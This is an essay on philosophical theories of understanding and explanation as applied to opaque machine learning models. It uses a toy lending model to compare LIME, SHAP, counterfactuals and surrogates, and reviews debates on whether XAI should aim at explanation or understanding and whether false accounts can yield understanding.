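# Philosophical accounts of understanding and the explanation of opaque machine learning models

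## What is understanding, and what is there to understand about an opaque model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make machine learning models and their outputs comprehensible to people. Some of the demand is legal. Banks in the United States must give customers a clear reason when they turn down a loan application, and Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that banks find this harder once they adopt machine learning. Much XAI research develops methods for extracting explanations from finished models. Philosophers have spent longer on the related question of what it takes to understand something, if knowing facts about it is not enough. Since about 2019, several have applied their answers to XAI.

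### How a trained model can be opaque

A machine learning model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, developers collect examples with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether each repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's answers come close to the recorded ones. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe this process for a neural network, a formula made up of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed function that works like a threshold. The training procedure starts with initial weights, measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers then test the network on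 examples they kept out of training. The trained network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a prediction, and its weights determine which prediction each input gets.

A neural network can be opaque even when none of it is secret. Its developers can print out every weight, but each weight belongs to one connection among a great many, and reading the whole list does not show why the network scored one borrower high and another low.

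Philosophers took the term "opacity" from the study of computer simulations. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) cites his stricter notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to a person if they could not know all those elements, given the kind of creature they are. Both definitions make opacity relative to a person. The same model may be opaque to a loan officer and clear to an engineer.

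Large networks are opaque even to engineers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to size, since a model can have so many weights and connections that even someone competent to understand its workings could never examine them all. The paper also argues that these systems will often be opaque in principle, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. This second claim is harder to establish, because it rules out methods of translation that nobody has tried yet.

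An opaque model is a trained model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they can read every parameter. Such models are popularly called "black boxes", which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains as cases where we see the inputs and outputs but not why the one leads to the other. The metaphor is slightly inaccurate for a neural network, because we can look inside the network but doing so does not help us follow it. Other kinds of model can also be opaque. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez (2019) repeats the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's caution that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact network.

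Stein and Raidl separate this opacity of predictions from what they call learning opacity, the failure to understand how training arrived at these weights. Designers have full access to the training process but still struggle to explain some behaviour. The explanation methods that philosophers mostly discuss address the finished model and its predictions, not how it was trained.

### A lender's model

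A very small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a lender has trained a model on its past borrowers. The model takes two numbers, income and existing debt, both in thousands, and computes a score:

- if debt is at most 20, the score is income minus debt;
- if debt is higher than 20, the score is 10, whatever the income.

The lender approves at 30 or more. An applicant with income 45 and debt 18 scores 27, and the lender refuses her.

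The model is transparent when written out like this, so the reader has to imagine that the applicant and the loan officer cannot see the rule because it is spread across the weights of a network. No programmer wrote the rule, and no single weight represents the limit of 20. The example is useful because the reader can see the rule and check any explanation against it.

### Explaining a model after training

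A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model, or of one of its outputs, that a separate method produces after training. One large family of these methods, called feature attribution, divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among the inputs and gives each input a number.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this without using the model's weights. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For the refused applicant, as long as the altered copies keep debt at 20 or below, LIME will recover the exact formula, in which each extra thousand of income adds a point and each extra thousand of debt subtracts one.

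SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, with the model's inputs as the members. The method starts from a reference case, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's actual values, measures how much the score changes at each switch, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose the reference is a borrower with income 60 and debt 10, who scores 50, and the applicant has income 45 and debt 18. Switching income lowers the score by 15 and switching debt lowers it by 8, in either order. These two shares add up to the 23-point difference between the applicant and the reference.

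Now take a different reference, a borrower with income 50 and debt 25, who scores 10. If income goes first, nothing happens, because above the debt limit income does not count; switching debt then lifts the score from 10 to 27. If debt goes first, the score jumps to 32, and the lower income then pulls it down to 27. Averaging the two orders gives this:

| Reference borrower | Reference score | Share of income | Share of debt | Total |
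|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 10 | 50 | −15 | −8 | −23 |
| Income 50, debt 25 | 10 | −2.5 | +19.5 | +17 |

Her debt of 18 counts against her in one row and heavily in her favour in the other, although the applicant and the model are the same and the arithmetic is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on choices such as the reference case, and means little to a reader who does not know them. These choices also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the inputs identically.

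For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the output. Some methods compute it from the model's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would shift the output. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the output changes. Longo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them carry. A map that highlights the watermark and not the horse exposes the problem. In their other example, a map highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old whom a model has classed as a young adult, but the viewer still cannot tell whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile affected the result.

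*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations as looking for the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the decision. The refused applicant would have got her loan with either an income of 48 or a debt of 15. These changes are equally small, so the method alone gives no reason to offer her one explanation over the other.

A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate the opaque one. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), it may do so across all inputs or only around a single prediction; LIME's linear formula is a local surrogate. A surrogate for the lender's whole model might be the rule "approve when income minus debt is at least 30". This rule agrees with the model for every applicant whose debt is 20 or less. But for an applicant with income 60 and debt 25, the rule computes 35 and approves,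 while the model computes 10 and refuses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and this surrogate is faithful over only part of its range. Páez therefore asks that the limits of surrogates be made clear, since a user who does not know where the imitation fails may be worse off for having it.

### Knowing why and understanding why

Páez argues that a man can know why the earth is warming without understanding why. The man has heard for years, from good newspapers and science programmes, that greenhouse gases are the cause. He believes it, and it is true, so he knows why the earth is warming. But he has never thought about the mechanism, and he has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity and its emissions stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa.

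The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge in terms of connection. A person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, and know almost nothing else about rain, but understanding seems harder to acquire in isolated pieces. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science were wary of understanding because they associated it with a feeling, which a conspiracy theory can produce as well as a good explanation can. Interest revived once Henk de Regt and others insisted that the feeling of understanding is distinct from actually understanding, much as feeling certain differs from knowing.

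The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows Jonathan Kvanvig's influential 2003 division of understanding into three kinds. People say they understand *that* something is so, which often amounts to little more than saying they know it. They also say they understand *why* something is so, such as why the house burned down or why the lender said no. This is understanding-why, and it concerns one particular thing. Finally, they say they understand a subject or a system, such as politics or the New York subway. Kvanvig calls this objectual understanding, and he takes it to require a grasp of "explanatory and other coherence-making relationships" in a large body of information. Linda Zagzebski similarly describes understanding as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole. Grimm's 2011 handbook chapter, *Understanding*, adds that the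 parts must depend on one another. On his account, someone who has read everything about the subway's history and routes may still not know how it works if they cannot see how one element of it affects the rest.

All three philosophers rely on the word "grasp", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Kvanvig for leaving it undeveloped. Grimm explains it by comparing two kinds of physical grasping. One can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or grasp a simple system of levers by moving one and seeing what the others do. Mental grasping is like the second, in that it is the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. In Grimm's example, a woman in a café knocks the table with her knee and spills her coffee. A friend who missed the scene can learn from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill, and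 so know why it happened, without being able to say whether a harder knock would have spilled the coffee too. Most people could say, but Grimm argues that this takes some mental work that accepting the testimony did not require.

Grasping, in this sense, is the mental hold on how things depend on one another that is supposed to separate understanding from knowing facts. Not everyone accepts this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa both deny that understanding draws on any special ability. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities: to know that a traffic light is red, one must be able to get the colour right when it changes. If she is right, the man in the greenhouse case still plainly lacks something, but it may be just a good deal more knowledge, not a different kind of mental state. Philosophers also disagree about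 whether grasping consists in answering what-if questions or whether such answers are only evidence of it, and about whether one can grasp something through a false account.

Philosophers also disagree about how different understanding-why and objectual understanding are. Grimm thinks of the object of understanding-why as a "mini" structure, of the same kind as the subway but smaller. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither type of understanding reduces to the other.

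The idea that understanding comes in degrees is less disputed. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses the example of explaining why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says in a classroom that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding, but the same answer would not be enough in an astrophysics seminar. Wei's view is that the child still has that understanding when judged by the seminar's higher standard.

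Psychologists also distinguish mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and causes, from functional understanding, which concerns goals and purposes. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, give two good answers to why an alarm clock beeps. The mechanistic answer is that a circuit between the power source and the buzzer has closed, and the functional answer is that it beeps to wake its owner. Someone with only functional understanding can still predict a lot about the clock without any idea of what is inside it.

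The difference affects how people reason. In an experiment by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne, participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a particular gene and attract butterflies that help with pollination. The experimenters asked why narps have speckles, which either fact would answer, and then whether another property of the speckles would also hold for other plants. Participants who had explained the speckles by the butterflies were more willing than the rest to extend the property to another plant that attracts butterflies, and less willing to extend it to one that shares the gene. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are cautious about what such results establish. They are confident that mechanistic and functional understanding have different objects, but offer only tentative arguments that the two are different kinds of understanding.

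Páez slightly widens the notion of functional understanding when applying it to machine learning. It now covers both a model's purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs, without knowledge of how the model works inside. Someone can understand one without the other. A customer who has tried a dozen incomes in an online loan calculator knows something about how the outputs vary, but may have no idea what the lender uses the score for. Páez also notes that functional thinking makes it easy to conclude that similar inputs will get similar decisions. That is usually right for the lender's model, but badly wrong near the limit. For example, with an income of 60, a debt of 20 earns a score of 40 and a debt of 21 earns a score of 10.

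### The refusal, the model and the borrowers

When the lender turns down the applicant with income 45 and debt 18, people may set out to understand quite different things.

The applicant most likely wants to understand why she was refused, which is a case of understanding-why. If the loan officer tells her only that her income was too low for her debt, she is in roughly the same position as the man who has heard about greenhouse gases. She understands the refusal better if she can see that she fell 3 points short, and that either 3 thousand more in income or 3 thousand less in debt would have got her the loan.

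She could have all that and still not understand the model. Suppose she finds a job that pays 60, but she needs a car to get there, and the car loan raises her debt to 25. From what she knows about her refusal, she would expect a score of 35 and an approval. The model gives her 10. Understanding the model, in the objectual sense, means grasping both halves of the rule, the limit that divides them, and the fact that no income is high enough beyond that limit. An engineer may also want to know how the network's weights produce this behavior, since the rule is a fairly coarse description of what the network computes.

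A regulator or an economist may want to know why borrowers default, rather than understand the applicant's case or the model. Borrowers' defaults are the target phenomenon, the part of the world that the model makes predictions about. The model may give a flat score of 10 above the limit because people with heavy debts tend to default whatever they earn. Or the lender's records may have contained hardly any such people, and training settled on a low number because there was so little evidence. The rule is the same in both cases, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model could not distinguish them. Doing so requires evidence about borrowers.

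The Stanford Encyclopedia takes from John Greco a distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. When a driver checks the fuel gauge, the fuel is normally the object and the gauge is the vehicle, though for a mechanic the gauge might be the object. A trained model can be either. An engineer studies the model itself, while an economist hopes to use it to learn about borrowers. Post-hoc explanations are also vehicles, in the first instance for understanding the model.

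Writers on opacity do not always separate understanding the model from understanding the world. Stein and Raidl define the opacity of predictions as not knowing what real-world patterns the trained function encodes, which involves both. By that definition, the model might still be opaque to someone who had memorized the lender's entire rule, because they could not say what fact about borrowers, if any, the limit of 20 reflects. An economist who has studied how illness and job loss lead to missed payments may understand default very well but still be unable to tell an applicant how this lender's model will treat her car loan.

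## Should explainable AI aim at explanation or at understanding?

Páez (2019) argued that explainable AI should aim at understanding rather than explanation. On his account, researchers should first settle what it is for a person to understand a model or one of its decisions, and then use whatever methods produce that understanding, even if philosophers of science would not count the results as explanations. The "pragmatic turn" in the paper's title is this shift to judging a method by what it does for particular people with particular purposes. *Axe the X in XAI* (Páez 2024) goes further and recommends the name "understandable AI".

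### Truth, users and trust

Páez argued in 2019 that explainable AI should aim at understanding, mainly because nobody can explain a deep neural network in a way that meets the usual requirement of truth. Philosophers of science have mostly taken explanation to be factive, which means that both the explanation and the statement of what it explains must be true. Otherwise they would have to accept that phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, explained fire. According to Páez, one can truly describe a network's general design, but the design does not explain why the network refused a particular applicant. One can also examine all its weights and still be unable to trace the refusal along a causal path through the layers. He adds that such networks are stochastic, because developers introduce randomness into data selection, training and evaluation. He thinks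 understanding looks more attainable, because many philosophers allow that people can understand something partly through falsehoods.

He also points out that users differ in what they know and want. A physics student is expected to eventually master the physicist's explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist to use a model. He endorses a complaint by Tim Miller and colleagues, who describe AI researchers as "the inmates running the asylum" because they tend to build explanations for themselves.

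His remaining reason concerns trust. A parole officer may reasonably decline to act on a model's prediction even if the model has a long record of accuracy and she has received a clear explanation of the prediction. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and that decision depends on what she stands to lose and how much risk she will accept, so two officers with the same information may decide differently.

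The points about users and trust do not by themselves favour understanding over explanation. A doctor can explain an illness one way to a colleague and another way to the patient, and both explanations can be true. An officer who understood the model perfectly could still refuse to act on it, so understanding does not guarantee trust either. The case for aiming at understanding instead of explanation therefore depends mostly on the claim that true explanations of opaque models are unavailable.

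### Can a thing be too complex to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject that claim. They hold that neural networks are already explainable, in the same senses as anything else in science, and that making something more complex never makes it less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis, and defend it by applying four well-known accounts of scientific explanation to a network that classifies medical images.

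| Account | What an explanation consists of | Example | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid deduction from true premises, at least one of them a law | A steel ball rolls because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near | Pixel values, weights and layout entail the class |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law and facts that make the event probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene raises a patient's probability of breast cancer | The training procedure and data make accurate outputs probable |
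| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that led to the event | Two sound waves, one of them inverted, cancel out | Signals pass from unit to unit |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon | Ribosomes and RNA build a protein | Units and layers turn an input into an output |

Erasmus and colleagues' argument is simplest for the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim introduced in 1948 ("nomological" means "involving laws"). If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when the law is replaced with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it. The new deduction is harder to read, but it is still an explanation, because this account requires only that the conclusion follow. Likewise, adding more causes to a causal explanation does not stop it from being one. Erasmus and colleagues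 grant that a long explanation may be a bad one, but they argue that it still counts as an explanation, and that people who call networks unexplainable mean that they cannot understand the explanations.

The choice of accounts matters. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, points to one they left out, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. An image classifier does badly by this standard because deriving its outputs requires every weight in the network as a premise, yet yields conclusions about only one kind of image. Complexity therefore does make the network less explainable on Kitcher's account.

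In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that Kitcher was evaluating whole theories, and that a deduction belonging to a poorly unified theory is still an explanation. They also find some unification in AI research, since the same training methods and network designs recur across many tasks. Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are. But the reply also shows how little the indefeasibility thesis guarantees, since a deduction too long for anyone to read in a lifetime would satisfy it.

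### One mammogram, step by step

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed the network that Erasmus and colleagues discuss. It rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in four categories. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and when the hospital put it to use, its ratings matched the experts' 90% of the time. A deductive-nomological explanation of one rating would go as follows.

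1. The mammogram enters the network as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness of its pixels. These are particular facts about the image.
2. The network has 18 layers. The premises include its layout, meaning which units feed which others, and the weight on every connection.
3. The pixel values and the first layer's weights entail that layer's output. That output and the next layer's weights entail the next output, and so on through the network.
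4. The last layer gives a number for each category. Suppose these are 0.05 for fatty tissue, 0.10 for scattered, 0.25 for heterogeneous and 0.60 for dense.
5. A further premise is that the system assigns every image to its most probable category.
6. It follows that the system rates this image as dense.

The deduction is exact, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Erasmus and colleagues treat the premises about the weights and the rule about the most probable category as law-like.

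### Are the weights laws?

Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that a description of a trained network is not a law in Hempel's sense. Hempel required laws to be general and explicitly excluded statements that only summarize a finite list of particular facts. A description of a trained network is such a summary, since each weight is a fact about one connection in one network built for one purpose.

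This objection succeeds by Hempel's own definition, but the deduction is easy to repair. Erasmus and colleagues could move the weights from the laws to the particular facts. The general premises would then be the rules of arithmetic and the claim that computers of this kind carry them out correctly, and the rating would still follow. The repaired version lacks an interesting law of nature, because nearly every step in it is mathematical. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the related observation that most philosophers in this debate borrow theories of scientific explanation and leave aside the fact that the models are mathematical objects.

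Páez relies on that fact to reject the causal accounts too. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires things that collide or transfer energy, and the numbers that pass between the units of a network do neither. The computer's circuits do transfer energy, but Páez sees no way to match events in the circuits to operations in the network. This is a fair criticism of Salmon's account as applied to networks, but it has less force against James Woodward's account, on which a cause is something that, if changed, would change the effect. An engineer can change one weight, run the network again and get a different rating. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use Woodward's account. They had set it aside because it requires explanations to be deep or satisfying, which they regard as a matter of quality.

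*Evaluating Explanations (2025)* takes a position between the two sides. It calls the complete record of a network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation", which is much the same as the mammogram deduction. It classifies this record as a valid causal-mechanistic explanation, but agrees with Páez that the record contains no general laws. It also denies that the explanation is a good one, since a good explanation would be compact and would use the features or concepts that the network had learned.

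### Can anyone check the weights?

Páez also objects that no one can verify which weights are in use, so no one can know that the premises are true. He appeals to identifiability, the property a model has if enough training data could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually lack this property. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Páez concludes that no one can tell which of many equivalent models produced a given output.

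That would follow for someone who had only the training data. An engineer who has the trained network does not need to infer the weights, because they are stored in a file that the computer uses to produce the output. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, explains that a network's hidden layers are called hidden because they interact only with other units inside the network. The word does not mean that nobody can inspect them. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, likewise says that people can usually look up a model's algorithm and general mathematical form, given enough time, unless the code is proprietary. A lender may well keep its file secret from applicants, but its own engineers can still read it.

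The 2019 remark about randomness has a similar weakness. Random choices during training affect the model's final weights, but once training is over, the same input usually produces the same output under the same settings. Páez accepts this in 2024, noting that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". A bank that trains twice on the same records may get two models that give different results for the same applicant, but it knows which one it used when it refused her. Chatbots are a partial exception because they normally choose each word by a random draw, though a developer can record the draw or turn off the randomness.

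So the true premises are available, at least to the people who run the model. Páez's complaint about intelligibility is still a good one. In a linear system, each input affects the output separately, whereas in a neural network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. The lender's model has one such dependence, since income stops counting once debt passes 20, but a deep network has a vast number of them across its layers. A radiologist could check every line of the mammogram deduction, find no mistake, and still not know what about the tissue led to the rating. Fleisher describes developers as being in the same position.

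This changes the argument for the pragmatic turn. If a true explanation exists but nobody can take it in, the case for approximations depends on human limitations rather than on the lack of a true explanation, and it weakens wherever someone finds a true account short enough to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such accounts exist. They hold that mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside networks for the causes of their behaviour, works because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, people do not have to choose between an unreadable list of weights and a readable imitation. How far this holds for large networks is an empirical question.

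Identifiability does cause trouble elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* treats explanations as surrogate models that people use to answer chosen questions about a system. If two rival descriptions give the same answers to those questions, both will look equally good. Suppose an auditor tests the lender's model only on applicants with debts of 20 or less. The rule "income minus debt" fits every result, and so does the real rule with its limit at 20. The paper recommends that a method should then report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one. This identifiability problem is more serious than the one Páez raised, because reading the weights does not immediately solve it. The auditor still needs to know which readable description matches them.

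### Does understanding consist in having an explanation?

Páez's proposal assumes that one can say what understanding is without first saying what an explanation is. Philosophers of science disagreed about this long before anyone applied it to AI. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens (2024)*, Hempel kept words like "understanding" out of his theory because he thought explanation was a matter of logical inference. Páez reports that Salmon regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of being able to produce explanations. More recently, Michael Strevens has argued that there is no scientific understanding without explanation, and Kareem Khalifa has argued that anything worth saying about scientific understanding can be restated, without loss, as a claim about how we know explanations.

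If Khalifa is right, the pragmatic turn leads back to explanation, because saying what people need to understand a model would require saying what explains it. Páez concedes that this would follow if explanations in AI were enough like explanations in science, which is why the question of truth matters so much to him.

He cites the philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist Zachary Lipton) against this tradition. Lipton argued that people get much of their causal knowledge by observing and manipulating things, without anyone giving an explanation. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even if they can't put it into words. A defender of Strevens could answer that this viewer has grasped an explanation but cannot state it. This is plausible, but it stretches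 "explanation" well beyond the deductions Hempel had in mind.

Henk de Regt agrees with Lipton only in part. On his definition, which Erasmus and colleagues quote, scientific understanding of a phenomenon requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. De Regt therefore considers an explanation necessary for understanding but not sufficient. His intelligibility condition identifies what is wrong with the mammogram deduction, since nobody who reads it can say, without running the numbers again, whether slightly whiter tissue would have changed the rating.

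De Regt also thinks that standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, physicists found only action by contact intelligible, but after Newton's success, later physicists accepted gravity acting across empty space. Páez adopts this part of his view and proposes to judge people's understanding of a model by how successfully they use what they know, for instance to fix, improve or game the model. An advantage of this criterion is that researchers can test whether people meet it.

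Erasmus and colleagues draw a different lesson from the accounts of de Regt, Strevens and Khalifa. On all three accounts, understanding requires an explanation plus something in the person who has it, such as a skill or a state of mind, so people can have explanations that they do not understand. On this view, XAI should turn an explanation that is too hard to follow into an easier one, which Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation. One of their examples is a network that computes the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" explains the same results.

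Fleisher combines elements of both views. He defines the vocabulary of XAI in terms of understanding, as Páez would like, so that a model is interpretable to someone if that person can understand it well enough. But he keeps explanation as the means to that understanding, and treats it as an act of communication that gives a particular audience information about patterns of cause and effect. If explanation is this flexible, much of the dispute over the word disappears.

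The two camps would still assess a surrogate model differently. For Erasmus and colleagues, the simpler explanation has to stand in a definite relation to the original one. If the network computes *f* and the surrogate computes *g*, one can sum the squared differences between *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) over all inputs *x*. For Páez, the main test is what people can do with the surrogate. A surrogate might match the network almost perfectly but be too long for any loan officer to use. Another might serve loan officers well for years but fail when the first applicant with a debt of 25 arrives.

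### Scientific models and everyday explanations

Surrogates were already in dispute before Páez's paper appeared. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argued that most XAI methods produce something closer to a scientific model than to an explanation in the ordinary sense. Their main comparison is Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day, knowing roughly where it fails. GPS, for example, would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. An expert who knows a surrogate's limits can likewise use it to work out what the opaque model would do in other cases, but the surrogate may mislead someone who does not know them.

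Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with everyday explanation, drawing on Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They want one or two of the many causes, and they get them in conversation with someone who considers what they already believe. The refused applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than approved. If the lender gives her a formula, she has to work out the answer herself, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to a do-it-yourself kit. They would rather tell her that an income of 48 would have got her the loan. That statement comes directly from the model, without approximation, but it helps her only if it concerns something she cares about.

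They also think that requests for explanation in AI usually concern one decision or one model, and so do not require general laws. If they are right, XAI never had to meet the standard assumed in the argument about whether weights are laws.

Páez accepts the comparison with scientific models but draws the opposite conclusion. Scientists understand a great deal through models, so he thinks the resemblance is a reason to build more surrogates, provided that they are as faithful as possible and their limits are clear. He also objects to calling statements like the one about an income of 48 "contrastive explanations". In his view, an explanation of why she was refused rather than approved must cite something true of her actual case, so a hypothetical claim about what would have got her approved doesn't count as one.

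Mittelstadt and colleagues disagree with Páez less than it seems. They accept that surrogate models help experts but doubt that these models help the people affected by decisions. Páez wants surrogates adapted to their intended users. Experiments could settle whether ordinary applicants can learn where a surrogate fails.

Boge questions whether understanding a model is ever more than an intermediate aim. He mentions a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot whose workings nobody knew, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might change their minds, but the ultimate aim in medicine would be to save lives. In legal settings it would be to hold the right people responsible. Boge argues that the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomena, and that understanding a model matters as a step towards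 that.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, hold that the products of XAI can contribute to scientific understanding if researchers make them testable and build them into a research process. Both camps could apply this standard to surrogates. For example, running the lender's model once on a high earner with a debt of 25 would refute the surrogate that ignores the debt limit.

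## Can a false explanation give real understanding?

The surrogate "approve when income minus debt is at least 30" is a false account of the lender's model, but it gives the right answer for most applicants. A loan officer who has learned it seems to understand the model better than one who hasn't. Whether she does depends on whether understanding is factive, meaning that nobody can understand something through a false account of it. Knowledge is factive, since no one can know that the lender has no debt limit when it has one, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding is too.

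### How much has to be true

On the strictest view, a person understands something only if every claim in their account of it is true. Jonathan Kvanvig takes a moderate view, on which only the central claims must be true. A person can then understand a subway system while being wrong about when a line opened, but not while believing that no two lines ever meet. A third view, whose best-known defender is Catherine Elgin, allows even central claims to be false. Elgin calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods".

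Elgin (2007) argues in *Understanding and The Facts* that factive views fit neither the way people credit one another with understanding nor the way science works, since scientists rely on models that are strictly speaking false. She still requires understanding to be sensitive to the facts in a way that is "sufficient but not slavish", which a false model can achieve by displaying features that the real thing also has. Carter and Gordon describe a more permissive position, on which someone could understand a subject without having a single true belief about it, but Elgin's arguments do not require going that far. In a reply to critics, Elgin (2021) also declines to stretch the word "truth" to cover felicitous falsehoods, because literal truth has advantages that they lack.

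Elgin has two main arguments. The first is that science often advances through false theories. Copernicus thought the earth moved round the sun in a circle, which Kepler later corrected to an ellipse, but Copernicus still seems to have understood the planets better than Ptolemy, who thought the sun went round the earth. The second is that scientists need idealizations and do not treat them as mistakes to correct later. *The truth about better understanding?* replies that a strictly factive theory can account for both. One way is to credit Copernicus only with the true claims in his theory, which has more of them than Ptolemy's. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* brings Elgin's view closer to the factive one by interpreting her as holding that falsehoods are valuable as instruments, because they help people reach an understanding that the falsehoods do not themselves provide.

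### A house fire and a bridge

Duncan Pritchard describes a man who believes vandals burned down his house, when in fact faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard concludes that the man does not understand why his house burned down. Páez responds with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is also false, strictly speaking, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

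On all three views, the man does not understand why the fire happened. His false belief is his whole explanation, so he fails both the strict and the moderate test. Elgin can also reject his explanation, because it does not connect him to any fact about the fire. Because he is wrong about the cause, he may well buy security cameras for his next house and leave the old wiring in place.

The three views differ on the bridge case, though less than Páez suggests. For a lorry crossing at 30 metres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about five parts in a thousand trillion. A strict factivist can therefore say that the engineer is relying on a true claim, that Newton's equations are accurate enough for bridges. A moderate can say that her central claim, that the load was too great for a corroded joint, is true. But the moderate then has to decide which claims are central. In general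 relativity gravity is not a force, so "the force of gravity pulled the deck down" is false, yet it is hard to treat that claim as peripheral when explaining why a bridge fell.

The strict factivist's answer also depends on somebody knowing how large the error is. Páez gives another example, of an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a macroeconomic model that cannot be literally true. I find this case harder, because nobody can quantify the economist's error the way physicists can quantify Newton's.

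Páez also quotes Elgin's list of three ways a model can be "true enough". It may be approximately true, it may depart from the truth only in irrelevant ways, or it may fail only in cases that "we do not care about". Newton's theory is approximately true of the bridge, but the lender's surrogate could be true enough only in the third way, and whether it is depends on whom "we" includes.

### Two kinds of idealization

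The standard example of an idealization is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules do not interact, which is false. They can also write a more accurate law, the virial equation:

*PV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)² + …

The extra terms correct for interactions between molecules, and *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, *n*/*V* is small, the extra terms almost vanish, and the ideal gas law remains. Physicists thus learn something true from the false assumption, that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. They can also use the longer equation to work out when interactions start to matter.

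The philosopher of science Angela Potochnik gives a more extreme example. A vampire bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not, which is puzzling if natural selection favours traits that benefit the individual. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson explained the behaviour with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any one round by refusing to help, but both do better over time if they help each other. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Unlike the interactions in a thin gas, the factors this model leaves out affect how bats evolve. Potochnik argues that biologists leave them out because otherwise they could not see the one pattern that interests them, the long-term benefit of returning favours.

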